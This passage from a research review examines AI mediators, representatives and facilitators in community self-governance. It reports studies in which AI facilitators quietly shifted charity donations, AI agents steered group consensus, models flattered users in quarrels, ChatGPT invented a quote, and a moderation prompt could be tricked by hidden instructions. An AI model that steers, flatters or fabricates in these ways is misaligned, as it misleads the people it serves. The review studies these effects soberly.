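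An AI can handle a contested provision by describing both positions, following the main version unless someone has good reason to choose the other, or referring the question to a person. These approaches work well when members want separate answers, but they help less with decisions members have to make together. A model can give two members different advice about the ethics of eating meat, but the community still has to make a single decision about whether to raise pigs for slaughter.

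Beltoft and colleagues tested their process in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. A group with that many bad actors would find this condition hard to meet. If it filled 12 seats by lot, the chance of getting at least nine members who act in good faith would be about 7%. The simulation also can't show whether real people would accept a document that permanently records their disagreements.

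### Sending an AI in a member's place

All these methods take up members' time. Habermolt, a public website, is meant to save some of that time by giving each user an AI representative. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the representative interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user has chosen and joins those where it judges that its notes are sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose one of its own. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method.

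The process continues indefinitely. When somebody adds a statement, the site recalculates the winner, placing the new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the representatives next look at it. Users can correct their representative's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their representative that another AI rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

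By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 representatives, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. To check whether those opinions reflected the users, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that representatives wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745. Those written after an interview about the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

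Only 33 opinions followed such an interview, and people who complete one may already hold more distinctive views. Still, the pattern suggests that a representative without fresh instructions tends to write what a language model would write anyway. Longer notes didn't make opinions more varied, and opinions from users who ran their own representatives, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. If nine of 15 members sent representatives to a discussion about pets, the system might report a consensus that came mostly from the models.

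Members still have to give the interview and correct mistakes, which takes the attention that the system is supposed to save. Informal groups tend to exclude people such as a parent who has to leave a meeting early, and for them a representative could be much better than no voice at all. But it could also speak for a member who doesn't want to help govern, and the others might come to see that as another form of free-riding.

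### Should a mediator aim at consensus?

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but doubts that a system that generates consensus fits Habermas's theory. Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), takes Volpe's point to be that Habermas never argued for designing deliberation to end in consensus. Agreement has value when people reach it by giving and testing reasons. A system that searches for wording people will approve may win their approval without this reasoning.

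Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), adds that the machine reduces people to writing opinions and rating texts, alone and in private. Participants didn't choose the topics either, since a language model generated the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the objection to the wider habit of treating political problems as technical ones. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, is more sympathetic. It accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation rather than replace them.

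Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, partly anticipated the objection. They wrote in 2024 that a group statement needn't express a single view. People may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly, and they can then use it as a starting point for later proposals. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but the designers also trained the system to maximise approval. A high approval score doesn't show whether members agreed with one another, thought the summary was fair, or found nothing in it to object to.

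That last possibility is the most serious for a community, because the easiest way to write something everybody can accept is to make it vague. Habermolt provides a little evidence. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using material from ten discussions. Two AI judges scored each statement on how well it represented the participants and on whether a policymaker could act on it. No method came first on both. The test was small and had no human judges, but it supports the suspicion that the most widely approved statement may not be the most useful in practice.

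Zaghouani responds to the critics by proposing that each of the mediator's drafts include a line naming the conflicts that remain. Members could also trace every clause to the contributions behind it, partly by having the system rewrite the draft without a given contribution to see whether the clause disappears. They could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and nothing would take effect until people had ratified it. Zaghouani hasn't yet tested this blueprint on a real group.

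The critics are right that approval is a poor measure of deliberation, but their argument is weaker when a group has to act. Cherry Hill needed a policy on cats, and a mediator that found one most members could accept would have spared it years of argument. Aiming at agreement is riskier when members are trying to work out what their community is for. Religious members and environmentalists might endorse a statement that they are there "to care for creation", and not discover that they meant different things by it until someone proposed selling the wood to pay for a chapel.

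## Do people stand by agreements that an AI helped them reach?

A community can adopt "to care for creation" as its purpose without having to act on it until, say, somebody wants to sell the wood. A member who liked the statement when she read it may want a different decision about the wood from the one the community makes. She may still accept that decision as fair, which is called losers' consent, but this doesn't guarantee that she will keep to it a year later.

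A person can endorse a rule and later break it, or follow a rule they dislike. A cat owner may endorse a rule that keeps cats indoors during the nesting season, then open the door in May because her cat is howling. Her neighbour may think the rule is silly but follow it for ten years because he thinks the group made it properly. A community depends more on people like the neighbour, but it is much easier to measure whether people like a rule than whether they will follow it. In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues asked people which group statement they preferred and how their own opinions had changed. Nobody had to live by the winning statement, so the results can't show whether anyone would have.

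### Three groups that wrote a constitution

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later adapted the process it had used with Anthropic for smaller groups. CIP's *Community Models* describes trials in which each group again used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot. To answer a question, the chatbot compared it with the constitution, drafted an answer, checked the draft against the constitution's principles and revised it.

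One group, Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, wanted a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain technical ideas with local examples. A group of Nigerian influencers wanted advice on privacy, misinformation and respect for the country's different cultures and religions. The third group, the Second Life Project, is a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so the project's members wanted a safer place to ask questions. In their constitution, they instructed the model to always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer.

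All three groups finished their constitutions and received working models. Afterwards, the same people often made little use of them.

CIP thinks it was a mistake to build personal chatbots. People who want a different answer from a chatbot can ask for it, so they have little need for a constitution that their whole group negotiated. Most people use AI alone, and they won't switch to a group's model unless it is more useful than ChatGPT. CIP concluded that such a project needs a clear plan from the start for how the model will reach users.

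Another explanation is that people writing a constitution quickly agree on principles such as "be fair" but find it much harder to say what a fair answer would look like or where existing models go wrong. CIP now suggests starting from particular failures. The rule about parole officers, for example, came from members who knew that standard advice could put them at risk.

These explanations rest on CIP's observations and its conversations with the groups. CIP gives no figures for how many people took part or how often they used the models, so "little use" could mean several things. The members hadn't promised to use the models, so they didn't break an agreement. Still, they had written down shared values and voted for the result, which then made little difference to what they did.

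CIP argues that collective rules matter most where no individual can escape the outcome, as in a hospital or a school district. An intentional community is similar, because a member can't get a different rule about cats by rewording a question. If members lose interest in a rule, they will start to break it, and their neighbours will have to live with the consequences. Voting for a principle also requires no sacrifice, so under signalling theory a vote is weak evidence of who will keep to it.

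### Accepting a decision after losing

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent by giving every participant a decision that went against them. They recruited 181 American crowd workers and varied two things. About half first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. About half saw a map of other people's opinions before they learned the decision. The map showed each interviewee as a figure, placed by how strongly a language model expected that person to support the proposal. Those who saw the map had to open the figures of three people with different views, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences.

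Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. After each vote, they learned that the decision had gone against them.

People who saw the map said they better understood how the group had reached the decision (by 0.77 standard deviations) and trusted the decision more (by 0.71). Their stated willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34, just short of statistical significance. Their support for the policies themselves did not measurably change, which suggests that people can come to trust a decision without coming to agree with it.

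However, these figures describe only the people who hadn't given an interview. For those who had, the estimated effect on trust is 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53), which is probably too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had explained themselves to the interviewer felt more invested and took the loss harder. Members who have just told an AI mediator what they think are in much the same position, so 0.18 is probably the better guide to how they would react.

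The design is also awkward because the decisions were simulated, and the researchers chose which people to put on each map so that opinion leaned against the participant. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they had suspected that the percentages weren't real. One of them stopped worrying after hearing their own recording among the others. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had arranged the balance of opinion. A presentation that helps people accept losing a decision can evidently do so even when the result is rigged.

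The study came closest to measuring whether people keep to a decision when it asked if they were willing to abide by one, but the minimum wage was hypothetical, so nobody had the chance to disobey it. The interviews suggest what real compliance might depend on. Several participants wanted to know why a proposal had won and did not accept majority support alone as a reason. Another would respect the outcome but wanted to be able to protest against it. One participant, who had given an interview but not seen the map, admitted they felt heard only when the decision went their way.

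### What a live facilitator changed

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments involving 879 people in groups of three. Each group held three five-minute text discussions about how to divide a donation budget among three charities, with different charities each time. Members privately wrote down their preferred division before and after each discussion. Their decisions had real consequences because the researchers then donated $7,200, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely.

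The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. In the second, 225 groups each had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI that looked for common failings, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked about them.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. They had little room to do so, because the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Participants preferred having a facilitator anyway, especially those who cared most about the outcome.

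The facilitators did change where the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the AI that asked questions than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the AI that summarised. Nobody had told either AI to disfavour that charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators often repeated an unusual division that one person had suggested, which made it look more official. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. But a 5.5-point shift in a community that spends $100,000 a year would move $5,500 from one purpose to another, and members might never notice.

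Participants often praised the facilitators for making sure everyone was heard. Yet members' shares of the messages were about as unequal as before, and the groups themselves wrote slightly less. The summarising AI wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the three human members' combined 128. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That seems a little harsh, because message counts don't measure influence. A shy member who speaks once and sees her point repeated accurately may have more influence than someone who speaks five times and gets no response.

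More seriously, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money, so members' trust is a poor check on whether a facilitator is steering them. The experiments took place in November 2025 with small, fast models. A current model might do more to help a group agree, and it might also steer the group more effectively.

### When AI agents are members of the group

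Unlike a facilitator, who stands outside the group, the representatives on Habermolt take part in a member's place. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI agents join a group as ordinary participants. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game. In each round, the players formed random pairs, and everyone described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more money the closer the two sentences were in meaning. Players knew that some of the others might be AIs but not how many.

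| Humans in the group | AI agents in the group | Similarity of descriptions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

The groups with three and 18 agents reached a similar level of agreement, but in different ways. With three agents, the shared description was close to how people had talked about the shape from the start, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, the people moved towards the agents' way of talking, and the group settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in that group used the final description but said they agreed with it less, which would not have been apparent from the strong consensus in what players wrote.

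People were generally less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale, other things equal. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, which Chen and colleagues attribute to pressure to conform. The agents began with similar descriptions and changed them less than the people did, so anyone who wanted to match the group had to make their own description more like the agents'.

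Each row of the table comes from a single group, and the last group had only six people. The low score with eight agents is the more believable part, because two other groups with eight agents also scored low when the agents had different instructions. But a group with eight agents running on a weaker model scored 0.73. People also don't care much whether a shape is a rabbit. They would probably resist longer over pets or religion, and might resent the result more if they gave in.

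Distrust of AI can also affect who benefits from an agreement. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divided 12 points and any two could make a deal. The screen labelled some players as AI and others as human, although all were human. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human (73 pence a round compared with 88).

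Other players left the supposed AIs out of slightly more deals, but the supposed AIs received less mostly because they got worse terms in the deals that included them. They received less even when all three players agreed. Describing the AI in the instructions as acting on behalf of a human made no clear difference.

If the same happened in a community, a parent who sent an AI to a meeting in her place could end up with more than her share of the chores under an agreement recorded as unanimous. She would then have less reason than the others to keep to it. The effect may be weaker among neighbours than among the strangers in the experiment, because neighbours would know whose AI it was and might have to see her at dinner.

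### Better petitions, but no more support

A text's success often depends on what its writers do after finishing it. The author of an online petition, for example, has to find people to sign it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million petitions from Change.org, which in 2023 added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access to the tool eleven weeks before users in Australia did, so the study could compare how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period.

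With access to the tool, the typical petition grew from 110 words to about 164. Its vocabulary became more varied, and independent raters found petitions from after the tool's arrival better written and more persuasive. The petitions also became more alike. But they did not attract more support. The share that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve.

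Corpus and colleagues also looked at people who wrote two petitions. Among those who had access to the tool only for the second one, 40.5% of first petitions received a comment, compared with 35.7% of second petitions. They present this as further evidence that AI access goes with worse outcomes, but it is weak evidence because second petitions did worse in general. The odds of a comment fell by 25% in this group, but they fell by 34% among people who had the tool for both petitions and so did not gain access in between.

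The researchers suggest three reasons why better writing didn't help. The drafts may have lacked the local knowledge that makes a petition convincing, readers may have suspected that AI was involved, or petition writers may have felt that the petition was less their own and put less work into sharing it. The last reason matters most for a community, because members who feel that a machine wrote their agreement may do little to defend it. The data can't show which explanation is right, because they don't cover how petition writers felt or whether they shared their petitions.

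Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions tended to attract more support, but afterwards this link weakened or even reversed. This fits signalling theory. A good petition used to take effort, so readers could infer something about how much its author cared. They can infer less when anyone can produce one in a minute. A well-written statement of a community's values may likewise become weaker evidence that members care about those values. Members still put in some effort if they argue over an AI's drafts and write criticisms of them, but not if they only approve the final version.

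### Flattery in a quarrel

Keeping an agreement often means repairing it after somebody has broken it. A member who has let her cat out in May might ask a chatbot whether she was wrong before she talks to her neighbour. The chatbot would probably tell her what she wanted to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

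To test whether this affects people, the researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version became about 25% more convinced that they had been right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single AI answer. Those who read a flattering answer were 28% less willing to repair the relationship. In both experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again.

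The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. If both sides in a quarrel consult such an AI before they meet, each may arrive with a stronger case and less interest in the other side's. A restorative circle is meant to do the opposite by having each person repeat what the other has said.

Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, so some may have apologised anyway. The experiments also compared one kind of AI with another, so they don't show that consulting an AI is worse than consulting nobody. Newer models may flatter less, and developers can tell a model not to flatter users. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection (2026)* used an AI to help people examine their views, with instructions not to praise, validate or criticise them. But if people prefer an AI that flatters them, many members of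 a community may choose one when they are allowed to pick their own.

### Could a mediator talk members into agreement?

An AI can also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

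Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

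Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, offer some reassurance about hidden persuasion. In their study, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot for several weeks. For some, it then spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

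Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention. A community couldn't rely on mentions being so rare, because its mediator would discuss the disputed subject every time. But even the people who saw the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. People with the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

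An AI mediator that favoured one side would fall between these two cases. It would write at length about the disputed question, as the openly persuasive chatbot did. But every member could read the same draft, so together they would have a better chance of spotting a slant than one person has in a private conversation. The facilitators in the charity experiments shifted money without any instruction to persuade, so members shouldn't assume they would spot every slant.

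### Does anyone check months later?

The experiments with groups provide a good deal of evidence about what people like, some about what they accept, and almost none about whether they keep their agreements.

| Study | Did people like the result or process? | Did they accept it as fair? | Did they keep to it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Measured | Not measured among losers | Not measured |
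| CIP | Votes on each principle | Not measured | Little later use of the models |
| Fulay and colleagues | Not the main question | Measured, after a simulated loss | Stated willingness only |
| Parisi and colleagues | Measured | Trust in the process | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |

There seems to be no published study of whether a group's members still kept an agreement months or years after an AI helped them reach it.

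The nearest evidence concerns individual opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)* bases its claim of lasting effects on 47 people whom the researchers questioned again after about two weeks. The researchers acknowledge that the effects over months or years are unknown. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees (2026)* followed 521 people in Britain for two weeks, and an exploratory analysis found that a role-playing conversation still had a small effect. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

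Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer. Between five and ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their agreement again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders, which began at 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. In a follow-up to the donation experiment, people made a new decision about giving about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

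Suppose members' average support for a rule is 45 on a 100-point scale, a discussion with an AI raises it to 58, and they adopt the rule. If the change fades as it did in that study, average support will fall to about 47 within a year. The members would then have a rule that, on balance, they no longer support.

A group decision might last longer than a private change of mind. Once a rule takes effect, people get used to it and their neighbours notice when they break it. On the kibbutzim, support for unequal pay grew after the reform. Members who criticised several drafts may also feel the result is partly theirs.

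An agreement to follow a rule might also be less durable than a change of opinion, because a member who stops following the rule gives the others a reason to stop, while an opinion that fades harms nobody else. If all 15 members of a community endorse a rule and each has a 2% chance of giving up on it in any month, about three of them will have stopped after a year, even if nobody reacts to what the others are doing.

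Koch-Gonzalez and Rau reported ten years without conflict over Cherry Hill's cat policy. No group has lived with a policy from the Habermas Machine for that long, because its designers published their results only in 2024.

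## Which findings should shape the design of AI for group governance?

Nobody has followed a group for years after an AI helped it reach an agreement, so designers have to rely on research on communities that had no AI. That research bears on six design choices: how much work to leave to members, who may change the rules, who owns the system, how disputes escalate, who counts as a member, and how people can leave. Some members of intentional communities don't want AI at all, and designers should know this before making any of these choices.

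### What do community members say about AI?

*CommunITy or DystopAIa?* (2025), an issue of *Communities* magazine on information technology, collects essays by people who live in communities. The editor, Chris Roth, doesn't use AI. Roth describes a fellow resident in Oregon who asked an AI about the local air quality on a day of thick wildfire smoke and got the answer that it was good. Roth also enjoys a community's notices and minutes partly because they show their writers' personalities, and finds that AI-written text loses this.

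kaseja wilder, a therapist in Eugene, Oregon, was at a meeting where members of a community had gathered to get better at resolving conflicts. Someone suggested recording it and having an AI take the notes. wilder objected to the environmental cost and was horrified that the others barely responded. wilder's child Mariner, who grew up partly in communities, replied that it would be wiser to look for less destructive uses of AI than to try to get rid of it.

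Two writers from Twin Oaks are more favourable. Erin Freely thinks AI could help communities track labour, translate and share resources. Keenan Dakota, who has lived there for over four decades, wrote an article with ChatGPT in about 20 minutes. It argues that people in a commune needn't fear losing their jobs to AI, because there is always something useful to do. ChatGPT's first draft quoted a warning from an "elder" at an unnamed ecovillage, then offered to add quotes from real communities. The invented quote did no harm in the magazine, which printed the draft as an example of AI writing, but one in the minutes of a meeting could do a lot of harm.

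These people chose to write, so their essays can't show how common each view is. But a community that adopts AI should expect some members to refuse it. Rachel Freifelder, a co-founder of the Dancing Rabbit ecovillage in Missouri, describes how easily a group can exclude such people without meaning to. When activists moved their conversations to the messaging app Signal, anyone without a smartphone had to rely on friends for news. A community should therefore let members do everything on paper or in a meeting, with the same say as those who use the AI. This takes volunteers' time, which offsets some of the time the AI saves.

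### How much work should members do?

Designers have little reason to make members do extra work to show agreement, such as writing a compulsory essay before every vote. Approving a well-written statement is only weak evidence that a member will act on it, but Sosis and Bressler found no sign that extra requirements helped secular communes, and even their result for religious ones is only suggestive.

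Recent proposals differ on which work to automate. Low and colleagues would have AI representatives do much of the reading and writing for members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to make information easier to get but leave people the slow work of weighing it, because that work is what changes minds. Their approach seems better for a small community, where neighbours need to understand one another's reasons as well as the result.

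The most useful work to leave to members is work that a proposal will require anyway if it passes. For example, a community considering a shared workshop could ask people to sign up for the cleaning rota before the vote, and drop the proposal if too few do. An hour of cleaning is a smaller burden for someone who wants the workshop than for someone who would approve it just to be agreeable, so signing up is a credible sign of support and doesn't add a pointless task. The AI can take dictation, translate and point out gaps, but members should give their reasons in their own words.

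A rota measures free time as well as commitment, which is unfair to parents and carers. Offering small jobs that people can do at any hour reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it.

Recording everyone's work can also backfire. Liminal Village, a technology-minded community in Italy, once tracked favours on a whiteboard with pluses and minuses. Roberto Valenti, a co-founder, reports in *Communities* that tasks people had seemed to offer as gifts began to feel like transactions. But Laura van Wijngaarden, the other co-founder, who did much of the daily household work, wants technology to make that work visible so that others share it. People may disagree about whether a task is a gift or unpaid routine work. A sensible compromise is to record regular jobs, as Twin Oaks does, but not favours.

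### Who may change the rules, the prompts and the model?

Letting people change the rules they live under was associated with success in the fisheries and forests that Cox and colleagues reviewed, but this is weaker evidence about groups that are deciding on values. With AI, the principle also has to cover the prompt, which is the written instructions for the model, and the model itself. A community may vote on a charter, but somebody then turns it into a prompt, and a company controls the model.

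*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) explains why the prompt gives a group less control than it seems to. When instructions from a model's maker and its users conflict, the model is supposed to follow the maker's. Even without a conflict, it may misread the group's rule, or someone may trick it with instructions hidden in a message.

The maker can also change its own layer. Beltoft and colleagues write that Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, in 2023, consisted of short rules from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one relies much more on broad values and the model's judgement. A community that used Claude throughout would have had no vote on the change. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major AI companies have explored giving the public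 a say in such matters but don't seem to have done so in any meaningful way.

A community has more control over its own layer, which includes the prompts. *Prompt Commons* (2025), a proposal for AI in cities, keeps prompts as plain text with a log of every change. In one version, maintainers accept a prompt only if it passes a public checklist. In another, organisations that represent a minority can also flag a harmful output, which suspends the prompt behind it until a review, and there is a right of appeal. A commune could let any three members flag an output in this way and rotate the maintainers' job. It could also keep a file of past questions with answers it considers acceptable, and ask the model those questions again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

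Most members will never read a prompt, so the person who can write one may gain undue influence, like the member in Jo Freeman's example whose husband owns the only printing press. Organisations that try to write their rules into software already have this problem. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, records votes and carries out decisions through code on a blockchain. Freely hopes communities will try one, but Balietti and colleagues found that small groups of insiders often still make the important technical choices in DAOs, as summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). Wealthy members can also dominate where votes depend on tokens.

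Two further rules would help. The plain-language charter should override the prompt whenever they differ. Members should also keep applying the charter themselves in some cases, since Neumann and colleagues warn that members who leave this to an AI lose the skill and may start rewording their rules to suit it.

### Who owns the system and its records?

Communities that owned their land survived more often in Bader and colleagues' data, though ownership may not have been the cause. Nobody has tested whether communities that own their software also survive more often, but a software company, like a landlord, can change its terms or end the arrangement. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists these as risks for public bodies that build on a private platform. Freifelder faced a simple version of this problem in 2013, when a company turned off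 the network her mobile phone depended on. She had bought the phone in 2003, and it still worked perfectly.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because a community can copy its records in seconds but not its farm. Drawing on Ostrom's later work, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone else, but storing it, correcting it and tracking where it came from take work. Members can free-ride on that work as they can on cooking or repairs.

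Garrido-Merchán describes two forms of shared ownership. In a data trust, a trustee controls the data and has a legal duty to the people it describes. In a data cooperative, the members own the data together, as they would a credit union. A group of 15 hardly needs either, but a federation of communities might use one to hold records and bargain with suppliers.

A commune that runs its own model on its own machine still depends on whoever can repair it, and Songaia already struggles to find successors for the people who maintain its buildings. Most communities would do better to rent a model but own their records. They could keep the charter, decisions and prompts in ordinary text files, with a printed copy in the common house, and try the same files with a different company's model once a year. Valenti recommends that any technology have a fallback, and a whiteboard could serve when the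 internet is down.

### How should a dispute escalate?

Ostrom's principles and Hutterite practice both favour dealing with disputes in steps. They are decent evidence for having steps of some kind, but much weaker evidence about what each step should be.

An AI is most useful at the first step in resolving a dispute, when a member can ask it what the rules say or prepare for a difficult conversation. It should not take sides there. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* offers a useful model because its instructions also tell the AI not to try to make people less extreme. For a dispute, one could add an instruction to ask the member what the other person would say. The next step is a conversation between the two people, then one with a human mediator they both accept. If that fails, a small panel hears the case, and the whole group decides only if the panel can't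 or if someone appeals.

The AI should do less as the stakes rise. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform that uses AI to produce transcripts, estimate whether a comment is toxic or off-topic, and track which arguments people have discussed most. It requires a human in the loop for most AI interventions in a live discussion, with particular care where the effect would be hard to reverse. Neumann and colleagues argue that an AI should only assist with decisions about members' conduct, because it can't take responsibility for them, and that people should be able to appeal. An expulsion vote would need all the protections the Canadian Supreme Court required in the Lakeside case, and would have to exclude any AI verdict from the evidence.

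It also matters who can see each stage. Ben Brownlow of Dancing Rabbit writes in Communities that he has never seen an emotional message to the whole community's email list go over well. In the same issue, Nimi Langer, a lawyer who lives on a kibbutz, argues that managers shouldn't shame members in group chats, because public shaming is a harsh penalty among people who live together. A message that publicly shames a member in effect skips from the first stage to the last.

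However, a ladder can protect a bully by keeping complaints private for months. Reports of threats, violence and abuse should go straight to people with the power to act, including the police. Private conversations with the AI also need strong protection, because leaders can use confessions against members, as they did at Synanon. The community's records should contain nothing from the lowest rung, and only the agreed outcome from mediation.

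### Who counts as a member, and when should a group divide?

In Cox and colleagues' review, successful commons were much more likely than failed ones to have clear membership. For a governance system, this means keeping a public list of who may propose, vote and appeal. A clear boundary can still be unfair, though. Tenants, teenagers and next-door neighbours may have to live with rules they can't vote on, so they need at least a way to comment.

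AI agents should not be on the list, because enough of them can sway a group, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels of Metagov, a research organisation, go further and object to simulating citizens' views at all, because even a good policy can't replace people's involvement in making it. A less strict rule would let an absent member send a clearly labelled note written with AI help, but not an agent that votes.

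The evidence on size is much weaker. Casari and Tagliapietra's model is still useful for thinking about what AI might change. If AI cuts the coordination cost in that model from *n*² to *kn*², where *k* is less than 1, and the fixed cost *F* stays the same, dividing saves money when

*n* > √(2*F*/*k*)

A community whose limit is 150 people without AI could grow to 212 if AI halved the effort of coordination. To double the limit to 300, AI would have to remove three-quarters of that effort. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because software can easily collect 300 opinions but does much less to help 300 people know and trust one another.

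So the system could prompt a discussion when, say, fewer than half the members have attended the last three meetings, but it shouldn't divide a group automatically at some threshold. If the group does divide, each part can control its own kitchen, pets and prompts, and send delegates to settle what they share. *Prompt Commons* describes a similar arrangement, in which neighbourhoods keep their own sets of prompts and link them at city level. A group of 15 may need only a notebook, since it would gain little from any of this.

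### How can people leave with what is theirs?

It would be a mistake for designers to lock members in by making the AI's memory of them impossible to take elsewhere, even though lock-in probably helped hold kibbutzim together. When a kibbutz member takes out a share of common property, the others are left with less, so they have some reason to object, but a member who copies the charter or the AI's memory takes nothing from them.

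The right to leave is also one of the few things on which Communities takes an official position. It accepts articles about any economic system or way of making decisions, but doesn't publish articles that advocate interfering with members' right to leave.

Anyone who leaves should therefore receive a copy of the charter, the prompts, the public decisions and everything they wrote. The community should delete the AI's private notes about that person. Records that concern several people are harder to handle, and there are many of them. Notes from a mediation may contain a neighbour's medical history, so they shouldn't go to a leaver without the neighbour's consent, even if this makes the leaver's record incomplete.

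Dissenters who leave together could take the same files and start a new group. The charter might also set out how to divide the money before anyone knows which side they will be on, much as Hutterites prepare both sites before drawing lots. Software makes this kind of split look easier than it is, because a group that copies the charter still has to find housing.

Easy exit has a drawback for those who stay, because it makes threats to leave more believable. In the community Roth described, five people got their way by threatening to leave. A community can limit the effect of such threats by continuing to follow its procedure when someone makes one. Making it harder to leave would trap others who have better reasons to go.

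### Why not optimise for survival or agreement?

An AI system needs some way to measure its success. Trying to maximise either the group's survival or its agreement could harm the group, even though both are easy to count.

Suppose 60 people vote on a rule and 45 support it, which is 75%. If ten of the 15 opponents then move out, support rises to 90% without anyone changing their mind. A system designed to maximise agreement would count this as a success. One designed to maximise the community's survival would try to stop the ten from leaving, but keeping them through fear, as Synanon kept some of its members, would score as well as fixing what they disliked.

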